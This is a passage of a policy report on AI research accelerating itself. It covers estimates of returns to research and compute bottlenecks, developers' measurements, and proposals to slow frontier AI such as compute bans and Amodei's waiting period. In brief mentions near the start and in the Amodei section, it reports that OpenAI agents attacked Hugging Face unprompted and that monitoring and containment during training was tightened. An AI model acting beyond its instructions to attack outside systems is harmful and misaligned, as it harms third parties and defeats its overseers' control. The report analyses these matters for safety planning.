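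Rules centred on release also do less about models still in training or used only by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's framework allows for earlier tests, but they depend on the company forecasting that a model could be dangerous during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber risk. It says that both made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The old multiples would have required tests during training.

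## Whether computing power limits AI that does AI research

METR's best guess is that using AI in research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. If AI systems did all the research that improves AI, progress might keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because each improvement would produce better or more numerous AI researchers. People in the field call this a software intelligence explosion. Progress might instead slow down, because the AI researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas.

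Safety planning depends on whether computing power limits AI that does AI research, because this sets the time between one generation of models and the next. A developer has to test and secure each new model before a better one arrives, and Anthropic's Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months or years, before society has had time to prepare.

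### The returns to research

The usual measure of the feedback is the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort ever put into AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples.

When AI does the research, efficiency also determines how much research gets done. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many researchers now supply that effort, so

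length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The ratio is 0.89 for r = 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 1.19 for r = 0.8, so progress slows down. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a gain of about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 8.2 years |
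| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 1.1 years |

If r is above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency. Real software would reach physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away those are.

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

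| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

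Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. Half of the estimates come from chess programs or computer vision, which may be no better a guide to frontier AI than the image classifiers Cotra used.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

The derivation assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. On a fixed stock of chips, they would have to share the same experiment compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their forecast that only this compute matters. Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits the pace of research, however many or clever the researchers are.

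Davidson calculated these ceilings for the case where researchers and compute carry equal weight. In terms of σ, his formula is

maximum speed, compared with today = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

An elasticity of 0.5 limits research to twice its present speed, 0.83 to about 32 times and 0.91 to about 1,000 times. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed out that estimates for American factories are around 0.7. On Davidson's calculation, that would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, and progress would then slow down because ideas get harder to find.

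Davidson doubts that evidence from factories applies. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI systems doing research could design better experiments, stop failures early and learn more from small runs, which has no obvious equivalent in a factory. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10x implausible and one below 30x doubtful, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

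He adds that the exact value within this range makes little difference early on, when AI supplies up to 1,000 times as much research labour as humans do. But by his formula, 1,000 times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and only 10 times as fast if it is 0.83, which is already a large difference for anyone planning in months. With 100,000 times the labour, research is 316 and 20 times as fast, respectively.

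Four months after Davidson's note, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes.

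Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with experiments counted in units of the largest training runs instead of in FLOP, because a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute as models grow. By that measure experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 data points therefore support an intelligence explosion or practically rule it out, depending on how experiments are counted.

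The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and that number is the input the second version is about. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

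The deeper disagreement is about whether researchers need large experiments at all. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as more AI researchers. Even a low σ would then not necessarily stop the acceleration. But if the experiments have to keep up with the largest models, the gain cancels out, because those models improve too.

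Davidson argues that frontier-sized experiments can't be essential to software progress. For ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, but software progress has not slowed. The argument is good, but part of the measured progress may have come from the larger runs themselves, through innovations that depend on scale. A fixed stock of chips would remove that source of progress. There is also testimony against Davidson's view from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and whom Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

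Limited compute can prevent an explosion even without a hard ceiling. Ho and Whitfill considered the case where σ is exactly 1 and compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This divides the effective returns by three, which puts them below 1. An explosion would then require r to exceed 3, which only the upper ends of a few ranges in the table reach. Davidson thinks that without a hard ceiling the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion. He therefore disagrees with Ho and Whitfill about r and the weight of compute as well as about substitution.

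### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Software progress is the numerator of r, so everything uncertain about its rate carries over. Epoch AI notes that some published estimates of r rest on the old figure of 3x a year, which Ho now thinks is too low. Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at about 2.4x a year. With that growth, software progress of 3x a year gives an r of about 1.3, and Ho's central estimate of 10x gives 2.7. The bottom of his range, 2x, gives 0.8. (If software has improved faster only since reasoning models arrived, the faster rate should not be set against the staff growth of earlier years.)

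Accounting for scale-dependent innovations lowers the estimate of r, because the calculation attributes all the progress to research effort, including the part that came from using the same inventions in larger training runs. Forethought estimated that efficiency at a fixed scale doubles every 13 months. Using that figure instead of seven months, with the same growth in staff, reduces r from 1.4, which is above the threshold, to 0.7, which is below it.

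Past gains at a fixed scale may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, however, because larger scales may make new innovations possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers looked for methods that work well in large runs because their runs were growing. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

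Better data could also get around the compute limit. Ho points out that AI researchers might improve models just by building better practice environments, which may depend less on the size of the training run. He still expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, and thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before he studied the evidence. But he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson, who is usually placed on the other side of this debate, gives an almost identical outcome a 10–40% chance. They nearly agree for planning purposes, since a 15% chance is far too high to ignore.

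### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, is also not enough by itself to produce an explosion in the model it comes from. The model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest of the research. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the population of AI researchers doesn't grow. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns on both capability and efficiency are above 1.

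Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that an AI model can do every task shorter than its horizon. Using the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The calculation counts only the share of horizon growth that comes from software, which Tadepalli estimates at 46%. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This is the weaker half of the analysis because METR chose its tasks to test models, and their lengths may not resemble those of the work at an AI company.

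Tadepalli then drew the six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, a figure that Tadepalli says is not a probability. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%.

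The model omits the computing power needed for experiments, so the true share of explosions should be lower if experiments are a bottleneck. It also omits the possibility that AI could become better than the best human researchers at judging which ideas to pursue, which could raise the share.

### What developers have measured

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several figures that developers have published on how much AI helps their own research. In a survey for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the company's models made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from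 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much AI speeds up research. People are poor judges of their own productivity, the amount of code written doesn't show how much research progress was made, and a share that grows 100-fold may have started close to zero.

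Anthropic's index of automated research, published in September 2026, is more systematic. As Tadepalli describes it, the company sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic says that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals. Outsiders therefore can't see which tasks remain to be automated, and those tasks matter most if the slowest part of research sets the overall pace.

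*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, uses figures like these to test whether the feedback can already sustain itself. Software efficiency and research effort have each grown about 3x a year, so r is about 1 and doubling effort doubles efficiency. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

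The actual gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

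This conclusion is fragile. It assumes software progress of 3x a year. At 10x, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, below the estimated gain of 9%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above even the original threshold. On the other hand, the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, and it describes people's productivity, while research also depends on compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the 9% falls to about 3%, below the threshold at either rate of software progress.

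In an experiment at METR, AI agents did less well at research than the surveys suggest. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. They found their first improvements cheaply, but progress had roughly stopped by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, kept finding more. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, but they suggest that AI can use up the easy ideas quickly and then get stuck.

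Developers could settle much of this with data they already have. Cunningham and his co-authors ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produced, and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There is almost no public information on how much they spend running these systems. To measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A much cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

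### Thresholds for acceleration

Developers' safety policies have set thresholds for the acceleration of AI progress. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the higher threshold for AI research was reached if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the earlier rate at about 35x a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000x in one year. Epoch AI measured 10.7x a year, which would put the threshold at about 115x. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but METR measured capability scores and used a different base period.

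OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at a fivefold acceleration. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This test doesn't require estimating r or σ, but it confirms the acceleration only after several generations of models have arrived.

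A developer can also run short of warning time when r is below 1. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every seven and a half months, which is about 3x a year, and automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress stays faster than the old pace for about 13 doublings. The first five, a 32-fold gain, take about five and a half months instead of more than three years. A safety team that needs three months to assess a model could finish one assessment in that time.

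## Proposals to slow frontier AI development

Governments and developers could give safety teams more time by slowing AI progress. Proposals differ mainly in which input they restrict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to ban large training runs, track AI chips and limit some research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would allow large runs but make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one.

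### A ban above a compute threshold

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement to stop developers from training more capable models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a version of this design and examines what could make it unenforceable.

States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure that only monitored sites received them. They would also restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI or on spreading one training run across many small sites. Each country would apply these rules at home and let its rivals verify that it did. People could keep using existing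 models, so they would lose much less from the ban.

The design concentrates on training because training is far easier to control than use is. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a few can run it. Weights are also easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett therefore wants the ban in place before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which he defines to include models that could substantially help build a dangerous successor. METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, so under that definition his assumption that existing models are safe to leave running is getting harder to defend.

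The restrictions on research are there because a compute threshold wears out. If software progress continues at a steady rate,

years until the ban fails = log(compute a dangerous model needs ÷ compute permitted) ÷ log(yearly software progress)

Barnett cites estimates of software progress from 3x to 60x a year. The table assumes that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today and that the treaty permits 10^24, a gap of 1,000x. The last column is for someone with eight H100 chips, which can perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak speed.

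| Software progress per year | Years until a permitted run could produce the dangerous model | Years until eight H100s could produce it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 10x | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60x | 1.7 | 2.2 |

States could respond by lowering the threshold. Each tenfold cut would add 2.1 years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest, but inspectors would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters, and they could hardly search every office that might contain eight chips. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. Every delay in the table is longer than that, but the delay would be shorter if the threshold were closer to the dangerous level. With a threshold at a third of that level, the ban would last a year at 3x and about three months at 60x.

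The calculation assumes that software progress continues unchanged under the ban, which is doubtful. Some of the measured progress came from innovations that save more compute in larger runs, and those gains would stop growing if runs stopped getting larger. Forethought estimated that efficiency doubles every 13 months at a fixed scale. At that rate, closing the 1,000x gap would take almost 11 years.

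The 60x figure is also a poor guide to this situation. It is an estimate of catch-up progress, which often depends on distilling a stronger model, and a successful ban would leave developers no dangerous model to distil. But the treaty would let developers keep running AI systems that do research, and those systems might speed up software progress.

### Would less compute slow the research?

Governments could avoid policing research if caps on computing power slowed it enough. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past innovations had needed and found that many would have been possible even under very strict caps.

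He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail. The original Transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, took almost no FLOP by comparison, but testing it required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the innovations used negligible FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and needed only a short trial.

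Barnett then applied two hypothetical caps, one limiting the total compute for an innovation to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and the other limiting the hardware to eight H100 GPUs. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

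A few innovations matter much more than the rest, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, would have fallen well within the hardware cap, since its inventors used a machine with about 1% of the speed of eight H100s. Its advantage over older networks was also visible in small experiments. Weighting the innovations by importance might therefore make the caps look even weaker.

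But the study probably understates how much compute researchers use. It covers the experiments reported in successful papers and leaves out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale, everything that companies keep secret, and all post-training. These omissions could be large for a company like OpenAI, which used most of its 2024 research compute for something other than final training runs. Barnett points out that researchers under a cap would also use less compute by running smaller experiments and giving up on bad ideas sooner, so their past use exceeds what they strictly needed.

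Caps may have more effect in future. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s in 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Whether they would depends on why researchers used more compute. If the easy ideas have run out, future researchers will need the extra compute, but if researchers used more because they had more, a cap would slow them less than the trend suggests.

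### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI progress without halting it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment (making models behave as intended).

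On 30 November, Amodei published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He instead proposes five elements for legislation. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and independent evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees.

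The fourth element is a waiting period. Amodei suggests that for 60 to 90 days, developers should not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Under the last element, developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams (2026).

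| Amodei's proposal | What it holds back | Anthropic's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, unless the government blocks a model | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Wait before a new model improves its successors | AI research labour, and so software progress | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Pacing tied to safeguards | Training compute if regulators block a run, or AI labour if they block internal use | Delayed one pretraining run and held back some models |

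Only the waiting period targets a single input, and it does not limit the size of training runs. This fits the view of Sam McCandlish, Amodei's co-founder, that training compute is a weak guide to the pace of progress. It also fits METR's estimate of how much AI labour contributes at Anthropic.

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier but exempts safety work, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to The National. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds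 that Anthropic postponed internal use of one advanced model, moved some technical staff to safety and security, and plans to move another 100.

### How much time the measures would gain

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI research might accelerate, estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the acceleration. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and calls these assumptions generous. If a law covered only "significantly" better models, developers could argue that each new model was a small step.

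The wait delays progress less than one might expect because developers can continue their research with the previous model. The AI they use for research is therefore always 60 to 90 days out of date. The later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one because the delay accumulates as AI does more of the work.

The delay in pretraining gains even less time. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay gains only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic recovers part of the lost time because its researchers keep improving their methods during the delay. If software improves 10x a year, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 23% less compute for the same result.

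Even on these generous assumptions, the wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. The agency could lengthen the wait, but most of the additional time would probably have to come from the rule that ties progress to safeguards. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that developers use for AI research. The cap would limit both experiments and the number of AI systems doing research, so it would slow progress whichever is the bottleneck. If the findings of Barnett's study of past innovations apply here, though, the cap would have to be tight.

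### The overhang argument

A common objection to a pause is that it may only store up progress. If developers stop large training runs but keep buying chips and finding better methods, they can use everything they have accumulated as soon as the pause ends. People in the field call this an overhang.

Suppose a pause lasts two years, and the compute available for a run keeps growing 5x a year. If software progress is 3x a year, the first run after the pause would have 225 times the effective compute of the last one before it. If software progress is 10x a year, it would have 2,500 times as much. Without the pause, developers would have spread this increase over several releases, and users, regulators and safety researchers could have learned from each instead of facing the whole increase in one model.

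Defenders of a pause can reply that the jump only brings AI back to the trend. In this example, nobody gets a dangerous model earlier than they would have without the pause, and everyone has two more years to prepare. That is correct, but the value of those years depends on what people can learn without more advanced models. Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 because safety researchers can study a problem properly only once they have models that show it, and the same reason applies here. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. If the worst problems appear only in later models, a pause delays research on those problems as well as the problems themselves.

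The size of the jump also depends on which inputs keep growing during the pause. If investors stopped increasing their spending because developers couldn't train better models, compute would grow only as chips' price-performance improved, by 2.2x in two years at Epoch AI's rate. Software would improve 3.6x at Forethought's fixed-scale rate. The first run after the pause would then have about eight times the effective compute of the last one before it, rather than 225 times.

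MIRI's design would limit the build-up of ideas better than the build-up of chips. It restricts research, but it lets people use existing models and tracks chip production without limiting it. Demand for running AI is growing quickly, so companies would probably keep adding chips to the monitored data centres, and they could later use them for training. If governments ended the ban in an orderly way, they could prevent a sudden jump in capabilities by raising the threshold in small steps and testing the models at each one. But if the treaty collapsed because one country broke it, the others would have a strong incentive to use all their chips at once.

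A waiting period creates little overhang of this kind because developers keep training and releasing models. This is an advantage over a pause, but it results directly from restricting development much less.

### Checking compliance

A limit on compute is easier to check than a limit on research, though not easy. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Governments have also accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett gives the example of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

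Smuggled chips and those in military data centres are harder to find. Inspectors also need to tell training from ordinary use, and training models to reason makes this difficult because much of it consists of running the model on practice problems. If states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to disconnect the chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. This check would be reliable, but it would also prevent ordinary use of the chips.

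Research leaves much less to inspect. Barnett suggests that governments track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. He thinks this could help because few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without being noticed. But researchers can move to a country that does not cooperate, and a state may refuse to open its classified programmes even if it has nothing to hide. Interviews would also achieve far less once AI systems could do the research. A state that discovers a violation can seize chips but can't make people forget a better algorithm, and Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

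Imperfect limits could still be useful despite these strong objections. If restrictions cut software progress from 10x to 3x a year, the 1,000x gap would last 6.3 years instead of three, even if much forbidden work continued. Trust between rival states is a harder problem, because a government may refuse to hold back its own researchers if it cannot tell whether its rival's progress has slowed too.

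Amodei's waiting period raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work under its 14-day rule. The blog concedes that Anthropic's October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

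Amodei's answer to such doubts is embedded evaluators, which the September essay calls the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. With enough access, they could check when a run started and which model had worked on which project. They would find it harder to classify work as safety or capability research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, improves safety but also makes the model a better research assistant.

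### Critics who want a ban and critics who reject slowing

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers Amodei's proposed waits too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland's estimates support at least Yoon's criticism that the waits are too short.

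Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the rule that ties progress to safeguards. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so regulators who decide case by case could officially approve reckless development. This objection is serious for Amodei's plan, which relies on that rule for most of the extra time. It matters less for a limit on compute, which regulators can apply without judging any particular model.

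Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He points out that the only federal bill the company had backed, the industry draft of October, contained none of these measures. Amodei has promised to make legislation on all five elements one of his main priorities. Anthropic's response to the next strong bill will be better evidence of whether it supports such measures than Bullock's doubts or Amodei's promise.

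Lifland accepts that the United States cannot slow down alone for long. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China clearly refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

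President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected that Amodei wanted to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator as the plan's weak point. He argues, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who could stop a model, and that rules written around the largest companies would help them shut out newcomers.

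The strength of Trump's objection to the waiting period depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up anywhere from about a third to most of that lead. Amodei proposes to offset this by combining the wait with stricter chip controls and better protection of model weights and algorithmic secrets. Controls that stopped the growth of China's training compute would add five to seven months to the lead each year, which would make up for the wait, but controls that leaked as badly as the earlier ones might not add enough.
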